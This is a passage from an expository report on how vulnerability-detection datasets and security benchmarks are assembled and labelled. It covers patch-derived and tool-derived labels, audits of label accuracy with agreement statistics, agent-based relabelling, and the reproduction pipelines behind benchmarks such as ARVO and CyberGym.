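A language model then reworded each task description three times. For each rewording, an automatic step made three new versions of the code by renaming variables and functions and reordering instructions whose order did not matter. Each seed could yield up to ten samples, including the original. The builders ran the tests on every variant and rejected variants that were too similar to the seed. This process increased the number of verified samples from about 1,600 to more than 5,900.

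The expansion adds new wording but no new flaws. A model that recognises the flaw in a seed will probably recognise it in most of the variants, so 5,900 results are weaker evidence than results on 5,900 separate flaws. The samples' mixed origins also make it hard to compare languages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 63.9% of the Python samples at the first attempt, but only 27.8% of the Java samples and 16.2% of the C and C++ samples. The builders attribute Python's lead over C and C++ partly to its simpler, handwritten seeds, so the gap does not show that models are better at securing Python.

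### Which flaws never reach a dataset

Each selection rule excludes a recognisable group of flaws:

| Filter | Example | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| A public record links to the fix | Sets of mined fix commits | Unfixed flaws, fixes that nobody announced, closed-source software |
| Somebody has published a runnable exploit | VulnRepairEval | Flaws described only in words; many mild or hard-to-trigger flaws |
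| Free, open-source web applications only | CVE-Bench | Commercial products, desktop programs, devices |
| No dependence on one platform | CVE-Bench | Flaws that occur only on Windows, for example |
| Critical severity | CVE-Bench | Lesser flaws, including those that attackers combine |
| A public report and a paid bounty | BountyBench | Projects without a bounty programme, reports that stay private |
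| Obtainable firmware | ReproBench | Devices whose firmware is not available for download |
| A fix in the project's own source files | Vulnerability Localization Benchmark | Flaws fixed only by updating another package or changing a build setting |
| A fix that touches at most 50 files | Vulnerability Localization Benchmark | Flaws that required widespread changes |
| A crash found by automated testing | CyberGym | Permission errors, weak encryption and other flaws that cause no crash |
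| A common weakness type with recent CVEs | SecCodePLT | Rare types of weakness |

Many flaws would fail several of these filters at once. An example would be a medium-severity permission error that users trigger by opening menus in a certain order in a closed-source Windows accounting program. It would fail CVE-Bench's rules on source code, application type, platform and severity. A fuzzer that looks for crashes would miss it because it causes none, and its fix would not appear in a public repository. If the vendor also keeps the report private, the flaw can enter a dataset only if the vendor builds one or shares the case with someone who does.

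## Labelling code as vulnerable

Most flaws have no public exploit, so dataset builders often have to label code without running it. They rely on a developer's repair, a tool's warning, or the judgement of an expert or a language model. Nong and colleagues could assess where the labels came from in 88 datasets. In 51, the labels had received some independent check. In the others, the labels came directly from patches (24 datasets), tools (11) or the text of vulnerability records (two).

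### Labels taken from patches

To produce patch-derived labels, a script first finds a fix commit, either by following a link in a CVE record or by searching commit messages for security-related words. It then retrieves the code as it stood just before the commit and labels every function that the commit changed as vulnerable. It labels the repaired versions, and any functions the commit didn't change, as safe. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu et al., 2024) lists BigVul, CVEfixes, CrossVul and DiverseVul among the collections built this way.

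A small invented commit shows what can go wrong. Suppose a developer repairs `parse_record`, the function that copied incoming data into a 64-byte buffer without checking the length, and makes two other changes at the same time:

| Function | File | What the commit changes | Script's label for the old version | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `parse_record` | `record.c` | Rejects lengths over 64 | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
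| `read_message` | `record.c` | Writes a log entry when `parse_record` rejects a record | Vulnerable | Safe |
| `print_totals` | `stats.c` | Renames a variable | Vulnerable | Safe |

Two of the three labels are wrong. The developer changed `read_message` because of the repair, but its old version had no flaw of its own, and the change to `print_totals` has nothing to do with security.

A commit that fixes a vulnerability can also make unrelated changes, which can lead to wrong labels. *Mono* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined MegaVul, a large collection of functions from CVE fixes. The commit that fixed CVE-2018-5269 also replaced one kind of internal check with another throughout the code. Of the 15 labels MegaVul took from this commit, 14 were wrong.

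Sometimes the commit does not fix a vulnerability. *CleanVul* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a commit that a keyword search selected because its message contained the word "attack", but which was about whether players of a computer game could attack peaceful towns. They also sorted 136 changes that came from supposed fix commits but were unrelated to a vulnerability. About 41% were changes to tests, 38% were ordinary bug fixes or new features, and most of the rest were supporting changes, such as adapting the code to a newer version of a library.

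The "safe" labels can be wrong too. Croft, Xie and Babar (2021), in *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction*, point out that a patch may be a workaround elsewhere in the program. The labelling script then marks the site of the workaround as vulnerable and the flawed function as safe, because the patch didn't change that function. "Safe" often means only that nobody has reported a flaw, so Croft and colleagues suggest that "unlabelled" might be a better description.

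Ristea, McFadden and colleagues (2024) note in *Direction for Detection* that a function that developers repair twice can get both the "safe" and "vulnerable" labels. Suppose developers have already repaired `parse_record` once, and a later commit makes it compare the declared length with the size of the message. The version between the two commits is labelled "safe" because it came after the first repair and "vulnerable" because it came before the second.

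### Refining the patch-derived label

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul by merging BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, removing duplicates, and relabelling the functions under two stricter rules. The first, OneFunc, marks a function as vulnerable if it is the only function that a security-related commit changed. The second, NVDCheck, marks a function as vulnerable if the flaw's NVD description names the function, or if the description names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file. They left out any commit in which no function met either rule.

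OneFunc would not label anything in the invented commit because it changes three functions. NVDCheck's result would depend on the wording of the description. If the description named `parse_record`, NVDCheck would label only that function. If it named only `record.c`, the rule would not apply, because the commit changed two functions in that file, and PrimeVul would leave the vulnerability out.

PrimeVul is still a large dataset under its labelling rules, with 6,968 vulnerable functions from 755 projects. But the rules favour flaws that developers repaired in one function or that somebody described in detail. Some labels may also be wrong, since the only function changed in a commit may contain a workaround, and a description may name the function that crashed instead of the one at fault.

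NVDCheck cannot be used for the many fixes that have no NVD entry. Li and colleagues used a language model for these. They collected 5.35 million commits from 127,063 repositories and used a keyword search to narrow them to 43,029 changed functions. They then removed changes to tests, using rules based on file and function names. For each remaining function, they gave the model the code before and after the change, the commit message and the other functions in the commit. The model scored each change from 0 (unrelated to fixing a vulnerability) to 4 (clearly a fix).

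Dataset builders can use the score to choose between a larger dataset and more accurate labels. Keeping every function that scored at least 1 leaves 26,518, while keeping only those that scored 4 leaves 6,368. In the sample the team checked by hand, 43.1% of functions were actually vulnerable at the lower threshold, compared with 97.3% at the higher one.

A strict filter can also discard real flaws, particularly subtle ones. Gao and colleagues used a model to separate security patches from other changes in MegaVul, and three experts reviewed 500 of the changes without seeing the model's decisions. All 350 changes that the model had confidently classified as security fixes were security fixes, but so were 19 of the 150 it had rejected. These 19 typically fixed subtle problems such as memory leaks. A test that uses only the confident cases may therefore be easier than the full collection.

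The results also depend on what information the model is given. PrimeVul's rules treat the NVD description as expert evidence, but Gao and colleagues withheld CVE descriptions from their model at this stage. They had found that the descriptions often focus on the damage a flaw could do, which made the model too likely to classify a change as a security fix. Instead, they gave the model the developers' discussion of the change, where available. In a sample of 500 patches, the model classified 86 differently when given only the commit message and the code. Human reviewers preferred the classification made with the extra information in 78 of those cases.

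### Static-analysis warnings

A static analyser can flag code that nobody has repaired, and it usually reports the type and location of the suspected flaw. However, most of its warnings may be false. In *D2A*, Zheng, Pujar and colleagues (2021) had eight developers review 166 warnings that an analyser called Infer had produced about possible security problems in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Only 13 of the warnings were real.

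D2A uses past bug fixes to sort such warnings. The team selected commits whose messages suggested a bug fix and ran Infer on the program before and after each one. If a warning disappeared, the commit had probably repaired a real flaw, so the warning became a candidate for the label "vulnerable". The team then treated a candidate as a false alarm if it came back in a later version or if the commit had not changed any code on the path the warning described.

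In the invented commit, Infer might flag a possible overflow in the copy in `parse_record`, and adding the length check should remove that warning. Renaming a variable in `print_totals` would not remove a warning, so this method would avoid the false label that the simple script gave that function.

Zheng and colleagues compared 11,846 pairs of versions from six open-source programs. After removing duplicates, they had 18,653 warnings labelled as real flaws and almost 1.28 million labelled as false alarms. These labels are weak evidence. When the team checked 57 of them by hand, 53% were correct, whereas treating every warning as a real flaw would have been correct 35% of the time.

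Infer sometimes gives different results on the same code, so a warning can disappear even when the code hasn't changed. This happened more often when Infer ran tasks in parallel, so the team used a slower mode that took 12 hours to compare two versions of FFmpeg, a video-processing project.

Labels from an analyser also omit the flaws it fails to detect. Croft and colleagues observe that a model trained on them merely relearns the patterns the analyser uses. In a test that treats code without warnings as safe, a model would lose points for finding a real flaw that the analyser missed.

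Some dataset builders instead use formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a program can behave incorrectly. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes it as more reliable than static analysis but more computationally demanding. Its example is FormAI, a set of self-contained C programs written by GPT-3.5 and labelled by a verification tool.

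### Expert review

Expert labels can be wrong when the experts judge something other than the item being labelled. Devign's builders had security researchers spend about 600 hours on labelling, but Ding and colleagues point out that the researchers judged whole commits. If the researchers decided that a commit fixed a vulnerability, the builders marked every function in it as vulnerable. The researchers could correctly decide that the invented commit fixed a vulnerability, and the dataset would still contain two wrong labels.

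The SVEN dataset contains 1,606 programs or functions, half of them vulnerable, selected from BigVul, CrossVul and another existing collection by reviewing the code itself. Its labels are more reliable, but it is much smaller than PrimeVul and covers only nine weakness types.

Reviewing even one function takes a lot of reading, and many candidates turn out to be useless. When Ding and colleagues checked labels, their reviewers looked at the commit message, the function before and after the change, the CVE, the NVD description and any discussion among the developers. Nong and colleagues report that only 25% of the promising commits that PatchDB's builders checked manually were security patches.

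Experts can also disagree for good reasons. Croft and colleagues note that no clear boundary separates ordinary bugs from vulnerabilities, and that developers sometimes patch code out of caution when no attacker could exploit it. They also say it is unclear whether a function that calls a vulnerable one is vulnerable too. The table above labels `read_message` safe because it assigns the flaw to the function that performs the unchecked copy. A team that counted every function an attacker could use to reach the flaw would label `read_message` vulnerable.

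### Generated flaws

When dataset builders create a flaw themselves, they already know which code to label as vulnerable. These labels are fairly reliable for small test programs such as Juliet's, but less so when a tool inserts flaws in bulk.

VinJ inserts flaws by transforming existing code, and it produced 686,000 samples at 0.4 seconds each. According to Nong and colleagues, only 69% were actually vulnerable. If that rate holds for the whole collection, more than 210,000 of the samples have the wrong label.

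*VGX* (2023) describes another generator, in which a trained model picks the fragment of a normal program where the flaw will go. The generator then tries a ranked list of edits known to introduce vulnerabilities and applies the first that fits. If none fits, it discards the program to avoid a false label. Even so, the paper describes the result only as "expected to be vulnerable".

An edit can fit the code and still fail to make the program vulnerable. For example, a generator might delete the length check from the repaired `parse_record` to bring the overflow back. This makes the function more fragile, but the overflow still cannot happen if `read_message` already rejects any record longer than 64 bytes.

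Newer generators use language models, which can adapt a flaw to the surrounding code. In *AVIATOR* (2025), several model-based agents try to add a chosen type of weakness to a safe function, using similar real examples as a guide. The result still needs checking, and *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a four-step check: whether the altered contract compiles, whether the edit stays within its constraints, whether the contract's business logic is intact, and whether the intended flaw is present. The researchers tried 49 types of flaw and could inject 25.

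### When the code does not settle the label

Some labels are doubtful because the item leaves out code that determines the answer. Gao and colleagues give the example of a function that uses a pointer, a variable holding a memory address, without checking whether it is null. The program may crash if a caller can pass a null pointer, but otherwise the function is safe in that program. Someone who sees only the function cannot tell whether any caller can do this.

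In real software, the cause of a flaw often lies partly outside the function that was patched. Gao and colleagues had language-model agents trace the causes of flaws through the surrounding code, requesting definitions and callers as needed. The agents produced explanations for 4,467 CVEs, and the cause lay entirely within the patched function in only 11% of them. Ristea and colleagues cite a manual review of single-function datasets by Risse and Böhme, which also found that most of the flaws depended on something outside the sample, usually the values passed to the function or the behaviour of other functions.

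Dataset builders need a rule for labelling functions when a flaw is spread across several of them. Ding and colleagues did not count such functions as vulnerable. This excluded some race conditions, where the outcome depends on the timing of different operations. A team with a looser rule could label the same functions vulnerable without misunderstanding the code.

Adding the missing code can help. Gao and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,128 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, with and without the context that their agents collected. The context improved F1 scores by 3% to 15% across weakness types for comparable models.

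For some flaws, even the rest of the repository is not enough. Gao and colleagues call a patch undecidable when it fixes a vulnerability that is extremely hard to recognise from the original code. Their agents failed to explain 1,106 of 5,573 CVEs, or 19.85%, within the permitted eight rounds of analysis. The researchers examined 100 of these failures by hand and judged 84 undecidable. They sorted the 84 into five kinds:

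| Why the code is not enough | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The effect appears only when the system runs | 28 | An uncaught error could make a device restart endlessly |
| The code breaks a rule that nobody wrote down | 21 | A program gave service accounts placeholder email addresses |
| The patch may be only a precaution | 18 | A new check guards against reading too far, but it is unclear whether the program could |
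| The answer requires outside knowledge | 9 | A driver must check a setting specific to one device |
| The patch mainly reorganises or improves the code | 8 | A developer moved a component to a new interface |

Multiplying 19.85% by 84% gives the paper's estimate that 16.7% of the CVEs are undecidable. This estimate is less exact than it looks because it depends on 100 hand-checked cases and on how well one set of agents performed. The researchers acknowledge that some failures came from the limits of their tools. In one case, a vague CVE description misled the agents, and they finished in two rounds once the researchers removed it.

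The figure may also miscount undecidable vulnerabilities. The eight patches that mainly reorganised code look more like ordinary labelling mistakes. Experts also rejected 8 of 50 explanations in which the agents had been highly confident, so some cases counted as solved may be undecidable.

Undecidable cases are a particular problem in a test that supplies only code, because a model can reason correctly, report no evidence of a flaw, and still be marked wrong. Removing these cases makes scoring fairer but also removes real flaws that depend on unwritten rules or unusual devices, which security teams still have to find.

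### Uncertain weakness types

Many datasets also record the type of flaw as a CWE. Several CWEs can be correct for the same code, as the three categories that fit `parse_record` show. This is partly because MITRE organises the list by level of detail, so two labellers can choose different levels and both be right. Kaniewski and colleagues describe ten broad "pillars", with classes, bases and variants beneath them in order of increasing detail.

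The public records add further uncertainty. Some NVD entries use categories that MITRE has withdrawn or advises against, and others are labelled only "Other" or "NoInfo" because there was too little information to choose a type. A CVE can also have several CWEs, and a commit can fix several CVEs, so one commit in CVEfixes may have several categories at different levels of detail.

A scorer could allow for this uncertainty by accepting any category from the same pillar, but the pillars are very broad. CWE-664, the pillar for improper control of a resource, covers 367 narrower entries. It also accounts for 52.5% of the category labels in the dataset that Gao and colleagues built from MegaVul, so a model could match about half of them by always answering CWE-664.

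## Measuring how many labels are wrong

To audit a dataset's labels, reviewers usually draw a random sample of functions labelled vulnerable. They read each function, its fix commit and any public record of the flaw, and decide whether the label is right. They seldom audit the "safe" labels, because there is no record to check them against. Audits of the same dataset have differed by more than 50 percentage points, partly because the teams defined a correct label differently.

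### What counts as correct

Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, checked 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each of four datasets. Two reviewers worked independently and then discussed their disagreements. They accepted a label if the lines the commit changed in the function were relevant to the reported vulnerability. They did not check whether an attacker could exploit the vulnerability, and they accepted the label in doubtful cases, including functions that only call a vulnerable one.

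By this standard, 80% of the sampled labels were correct in Devign, 54.3% in BigVul, 28.6% in D2A and 100% in Juliet. The paper's headline range of 20% to 71% is the share of labels that are wrong in the three datasets of real code. It is easy to mistake for the share that are correct, which covers a similar range, from 29% to 80%.

*DiverseVul* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) was stricter, counting a label as correct only if the vulnerability was entirely within the labelled function. This ruled out callers of a vulnerable function and functions that contained only part of a flaw. Of 50 labels from its own dataset, 60% were correct, compared with 36% of 50 drawn from BigVul, CrossVul and CVEfixes together. In 4% of the DiverseVul sample, the label was wrong because the commit had changed only the function's spacing.

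In 2024, Ding and colleagues used the same definition to check 50 functions per dataset, with three reviewers deciding each label by majority vote. They judged 94% of SVEN's labels correct, but only 24% of those in CodeXGLUE, a collection of coding benchmarks that includes Devign. In their own dataset, PrimeVul, they judged 92% of the labels from the NVDCheck rule and 86% of those from OneFunc correct.

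Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, checked 100 functions from each of three datasets to see whether each function was the source of the vulnerability. If developers could have fixed a flaw in either the calling function or the called one, the researchers counted only the called function as the source. They judged 47% of the labels correct in Devign, 39% in BigVul and 65% in DiverseVul. For these 151 functions, they could not have recognised any as vulnerable from its own code alone.

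How many labels count as wrong depends on the definition. In the invented commit from the discussion of patch-derived labels, a script labelled three functions vulnerable: `parse_record`, which has the flaw, `read_message`, which calls `parse_record`, and `print_totals`, which is unrelated. The three stricter teams would accept only the label on `parse_record`. Croft and colleagues would probably also accept the one on `read_message`, because they gave callers the benefit of the doubt.

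### Three results for Devign

The results for Devign differ most:

| Audit | Functions checked | Labels accepted | Range at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | 70 | 80% | 72–88% |
| Risse and colleagues | 100 | 47% | 39–55% |
| Ding and colleagues | 50 | 24% | 14–34% |

The last column allows for the luck of the draw. If a share *p* of *n* sampled labels is correct, the margin of error at 90% confidence is approximately

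1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The margin of error is widest when half the labels are correct. For 70 labels, that maximum is 1.645 × √(0.25 / 70) = 0.098 at 90% confidence, or about ten points either way. At 95% confidence, it would be nearly 12 points. The three ranges in the table do not overlap, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain the differences.

Ding and colleagues attribute most of the gap between their result and the 80% figure to their stricter criteria. But their breakdown suggests that the treatment of callers and shared flaws accounts for only part of it. In their sample, 24% of the functions were vulnerable, 18% contained part of a flaw spread across several functions, and 58% had nothing to do with security. Counting the 18% as vulnerable would raise the figure to only 42%.

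The larger disagreement seems to be about which commits fix vulnerabilities. Croft and colleagues attribute 36% of the errors they found in Devign, or about 7% of their whole sample, to commits wrongly identified as fixes. Risse and colleagues put 27% of their sample in a similar category. Ding and colleagues say most of their 58% came from commits unrelated to security, such as one whose message mentioned "instrument memory management". A reviewer who takes a word like "memory" as a sign of a security fix will accept many labels that a more sceptical reviewer rejects.

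Croft and colleagues say that they checked only functions labelled vulnerable in their 2023 audit. Risse and colleagues misread this when they suggest, as another reason, that the audit also covered safe functions, whose labels are more likely to be correct.

### How far reviewers agree

*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared two teams' published verdicts and found that all 70 BigVul functions in the 2023 audit were also among the 100 that Risse's team checked. The two teams disagreed on 16 of the 70. Sampling error cannot explain the disagreement, because both teams judged the same functions.

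Some of their agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa is a standard way to allow for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. The two teams agreed on 77.1% of the functions and would have agreed on 48.9% by chance, so κ = (0.771 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) = 0.55. Reviewers on the same team agreed only slightly more, with a kappa of 0.63 in the 2023 audit and 0.64 in Risse's. Even experts who have agreed on a definition often disagree about individual functions.

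A small sample also cannot separate datasets with similar accuracy. SVEN's 94% and the 92% and 86% for PrimeVul's two rules represent 47, 46 and 43 correct labels out of 50, which are too close to rank. The 25% accuracy that Ding and colleagues quote for BigVul comes from the pooled sample in *DiverseVul*, where the percentages correspond to 8 correct labels out of 32, with a margin of error of nearly 13 points.

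Larger samples take a lot of expert time. Narrowing the margin of error to five points at 90% confidence requires about 270 functions when half the labels are correct. Risse's team spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions, or over half an hour per function, even though they gave up on any function that neither reviewer could decide within 15 minutes.

A script can find some labelling errors without an expert by searching for identical functions with opposite labels. Zhang and Chen compared functions in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, ignoring comments and spacing, and found that 2,707 of the 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable also appeared with a "safe" label. Most of these conflicts were between datasets, so a builder would discover them only when merging the datasets.

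Identical functions can have opposite labels without anyone having made a mistake. In Juliet, where Croft and colleagues found no wrong labels in their sample, a quarter of the functions had an identical copy with the opposite label. Some of Juliet's helper functions perform an unsafe operation that causes harm only when they receive certain values, so the same helper can appear in both a vulnerable program and a safe one.

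Independent checking of labels does not seem to be spreading among datasets of code samples. In the survey by Nong and colleagues, three of the eight such datasets published up to 2023 had independently checked labels, compared with two of the seven from 2026. These numbers are too small to show a decline. VulSpot, a recent dataset of 503,332 functions, grades its labels by confidence. Its paper, *Beyond the Diff* (2026), says that the grades reduce label errors but do not remove them, and lists a manual audit of each grade as future work.

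### Testing every label

Zhang and Chen avoided sampling error by testing all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. For each function, an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, rebuilt the program as it stood before and after the fix, worked out what the flaw might be, and wrote inputs intended to trigger it. The agent revised inputs that failed and ran each successful input on both versions. If it could not build the whole program, it compiled the function with the surrounding code relevant to the suspected flaw.

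The agent confirmed a label if it ran the complete original function and observed a security-relevant failure that the function had caused. After a human review of a sample, the results were:

| Outcome | BigVul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as vulnerable | 40.5% | 92.2% | 55.7% | 57.2% |
| Corrected to "not vulnerable" | 43.4% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 19.0% |
| Tested but undecided | 13.6% | 6.2% | 32.3% | 22.3% |
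| Not successfully tested | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Number of functions | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 | 35,849 |

A single fix can produce several wrong labels. One commit in zstd, a compression library, changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four as vulnerable. In three of them, the commit only added debugging messages. The fourth could write one byte past the end of a buffer, and the agent triggered this error in the old version but not in the repaired one. The agent confirmed that label and corrected the other three. An earlier attempt had also produced a memory error, but that error was in the agent's own test code, so the agent marked the attempt as superseded and kept it on record.

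A failed attack does not prove that code is safe. A tester who sent `parse_record` only messages of up to 64 bytes would never see its buffer overflow. Even an input that triggers the flaw may have no visible effect. In the zstd case, the extra byte lands in neighbouring memory and the program keeps running, so a tester needs a sanitizer to notice it. The dataset's copy of the function may also be incomplete. One BigVul item contains only 23 lines of a 129-line function and omits the flaw, so the extract runs without error.

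Zhang and Chen therefore required seven kinds of evidence before correcting a label:

- a run that others can repeat, with complete logs
- proof that the labelled function ran
- proof that the disputed line or branch ran
- a saved input aimed at the suspected flaw
- a detection method that could have revealed the flaw
- a record of how widely the agent searched
- a comparison with the complete original source

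The agent also had to explain from the code why the label was wrong, for example because an existing check handled the dangerous input. If any of this was missing, the label stayed undecided. A "corrected" label doesn't prove that the function is safe, because the function could have a different flaw that nobody tested for.

Because the agent left some functions undecided, its results give only a range for each dataset's label accuracy. If all its decisions are correct, between 40% and 57% of BigVul's labels are correct, depending on how many of the undecided functions are vulnerable. The range is 56% to 89% for DiverseVul and 92% to 99% for PrimeVul. This supports the manual audits' finding that PrimeVul's labels are much more accurate than BigVul's.

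### Checking the agent's decisions

Zhang and Chen each reviewed 581 of the decisions (300 confirmations and 281 corrections) without knowing what the agent had concluded. They examined the source code, inputs and logs, and agreed on a verdict for each decision. The evidence supported 90% to 92% of the confirmations, depending on the dataset, and 92.6% to 99% of the corrections. Of the 36 decisions that failed the review, the evidence contradicted 12 and was insufficient to support the other 24.

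If the same rates hold for the unreviewed decisions, about 1,900 of the 20,510 confirmations lack adequate support. The review was blinded but not independent, since the reviewers had helped write the criteria. The review also does not show whether the agent would reach the same decisions again, because each one came from a single run.

Comparison with the earlier manual audits gives an outside check:

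| Comparison | Functions with two verdicts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and Risse and colleagues, BigVul | 92 | 77.2% | 0.55 |
| Agent and Croft and colleagues, BigVul | 63 | 68.2% | 0.36 |
| Agent and Risse and colleagues, DiverseVul | 87 | 78.2% | 0.50 |
| The two human teams, BigVul | 70 | 77.1% | 0.55 |

On BigVul, the agent agreed with Risse's team about as well as the two human teams agreed with each other. These figures exclude the functions the agent could not decide, which may be the hardest.

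Many of the disagreements again come from different definitions. The agent and Risse's team disagreed on 21 BigVul functions, and in 17 of them the agent confirmed a label that the humans rejected. For seven of the 17, the humans blamed another function in the same commit, and for the other ten they did not think the commit was a security fix. Under its rule, the agent confirms a label if the function causes a real security-relevant failure, even if that failure is not the one in the CVE record or an attacker could not reach it in the full program. A function with a confirmed label may therefore not contain the reported vulnerability.

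The recorded type of flaw can be wrong as well. The CVE record for the zstd flaw describes a race condition, but the agent found a missing size check. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) used another agent to assign weakness types from the code of 15,556 open-source CVEs. Only 49.7% of the NVD's categories matched the agent's exactly. A mismatch isn't always an NVD error, because several categories can fit one flaw and the agent makes mistakes too. On 100 CVEs that people had labelled carefully, the agent's first choice was right 85% of the time.

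### What corrected labels do to scores

Croft and colleagues trained the LineVul detector on each dataset and tested it on the functions they had checked by hand. When they replaced the original labels with their corrected ones, precision (the share of warnings that are right) fell by 29% for Devign, 50% for BigVul and 80% for D2A.

These drops in precision mostly reflect the label error rates. Every function in the test was originally labeled "vulnerable", so every warning counted as correct and precision started at 100%. If a detector had flagged these functions at random, its precision would have dropped by about 20%, 46% and 71%.

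Zhang and Chen ran a more informative test with five detectors. They first trained and tested each one on the original labels, then scored the same trained detector against corrected labels, and finally retrained it on corrected labels. The F1 scores for BigVul were:

| Detector | Original training and test labels | Original training, corrected test | Corrected training and test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
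| CodeT5 | 88.4% | 61.0% | 70.5% |
| LineVul | 85.5% | 59.4% | 66.5% |
| DeepDFA | 67.8% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| ReVeal | 33.4% | 22.3% | 19.8% |
| Devign (a detector from the same paper as the dataset) | 27.0% | 23.0% | 23.6% |

All five scores fell when the test labels changed. LineVul's precision dropped from 90.7% to 46.7%, but it still caught nearly the same share of vulnerable functions. Many of its false warnings had counted as correct only because the test labels contained the same kinds of errors as the training labels. The scores on DiverseVul fell less, by 5 to 9 points.

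The corrected labels also changed the detectors' ranking. DeepDFA rose from third to first before retraining, although the comparison is imperfect because DeepDFA could not process every function and used a newly chosen warning threshold.

Zhang and Chen also removed undecided functions and duplicates, so the corrected labels explain only part of the fall. To measure that part, they ran another test without the functions whose labels they had corrected. CodeT5 scored 81.7% on BigVul in this test, up from 61.0% with them included, so the corrected functions account for roughly 21 of the 27 points it had lost.

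Retraining on corrected labels raised the scores of four of the five detectors on each dataset. On BigVul, most of this gain depended on including the corrected functions in the test. Without them, four of the five detectors scored higher when trained on the original labels. On DiverseVul, four still scored higher with corrected training when those functions were excluded. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

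### PrimeVul's fall in F1

Ding and colleagues (2024) trained StarCoder2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on BigVul. Its F1 score was 68.26% on BigVul's test set but only 3.09% on PrimeVul's. This drop can be hard to interpret because several things differed between the two tests. When they trained the model on PrimeVul instead, it scored 18.05% on PrimeVul's test set, so part of the drop came from training on one dataset and testing on another.

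Better labels are only one possible reason for the remaining gap of 50 points. Ding and colleagues also removed duplicates, whereas 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set had exact copies in its training set. They trained on older commits and tested on newer ones, and kept functions from the same commit together. Vulnerable functions made up 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set, compared with 5.8% of BigVul as a whole, and a lower share tends to reduce F1 even if the detector is equally good.

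CodeT5's F1 score fell by 18 points when Zhang and Chen trained and tested it on corrected BigVul labels instead of the originals. It fell by 45 points, from 64.93% to 19.7%, when Ding and colleagues trained and tested it on PrimeVul instead of BigVul. The two teams used different setups, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that correcting the labels accounts for less than half of the drop on PrimeVul.

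## Labelling and grading by running the code

When dataset builders can run a vulnerable program, they can test its label instead of relying on someone's reading of the code. They restore the program as it was before the repair and show that a PoC triggers the flaw before the repair but not after it. The same test can grade a model's answers. VulValidate used such tests to check existing labels, while some builders accept a case only if it passes one.

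### Restoring the old program

Old programs are often hard to build. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier team that spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 vulnerabilities, about ten hours each. A project's history preserves its source code, but the program also needs other software that keeps changing. ImageMagick, an image-processing program, relies on 15 separate components. If a builder rolls back only ImageMagick, the old code is combined with newer components and the build will probably fail. Download addresses also stop working when projects move to a new host.

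ARVO's tool intercepts the download commands in a build script and fetches each component as it stood at the time. The team replaces dead addresses by hand, which takes a few hours a season because many projects share the same missing files. In a comparison, the tool reproduced 81% of the flaws, while OSS-Fuzz's own tool reproduced about 37%. For each flaw, ARVO builds the vulnerable version and confirms that the recorded input crashes it, then builds the repaired version and confirms that the same input does not. It discards the flaw if either check fails. ARVO now contains 6,138 flaws from 311 projects.

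Builders also need to know which commit fixed the flaw. OSS-Fuzz usually tests a project once a day, so it records only a range of commits that contains the fix. In one ImageMagick case, OSS-Fuzz detected the fix at a commit that only updated the change log, while the real fix was among 14 commits that changed 83 files. ARVO searches the range by building a commit near the middle, running the PoC, and repeating the process in the half that contains the fix. It identified the right patch 89.4% of the time.

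When Mei and colleagues ran the programs, they also found incorrect information in 1,518 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records (14.5%). Over 300 of the flaws that OSS-Fuzz listed as fixed still crashed the latest version of the program.

Most CVEs do not come from OSS-Fuzz and have no ready-made PoC. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a team of language-model agents to reproduce them. The first agent built the old program for 81.7% of 898 candidates. The second found or wrote a working PoC for 39.4% of those, and the third produced a working patch for 69.2% of the cases with a PoC. That left 200 verified cases, and SEC-bench has since grown to 300. Two of the researchers inspected every case, partly to remove fixes that developers had posted in the bug reports. A script that reran the PoC before and after each patch found 17 cases that needed correcting.

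### How CyberGym reached 1,507 tasks

OSS-Fuzz supplies most of what a reproduction task needs, including an input that triggers the crash (the PoC), build scripts and a record of when the crash stopped. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) could therefore assemble 1,507 tasks without writing a PoC for each. It took 1,368 from ARVO and added 139 newer flaws from OSS-Fuzz. The other security benchmarks in its comparison had at most 200 tasks each.

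Only a description of each flaw was missing, so the team had GPT-4.1 write one by rephrasing the fix commit's message. They used the same model to remove cases where the message was too vague or described several fixes. People checked 300 cases and found this filter 96% precise. The team then reran each PoC on both versions and removed near-duplicates.

In the main setting, an agent receives the description and the old source code, which has a median length of 387,491 lines. The agent can test inputs on the old program but never sees the repaired one. The best agent in the 2025 paper succeeded on 22.0% of the tasks it tried. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), also tests whether agents can find flaws and repair them.

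The rule that an input must crash the old version but not the repaired one assumes that the repair worked. This was not always true in CyberGym, where 759 of the inputs that agents produced crashed the repaired versions. CyberGym traced 18 cases to incomplete patches and substituted later versions that fully fixed the flaw. But it could find these cases only where an agent's input happened to expose the problem.

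### Inconsistent tasks in CyberGym

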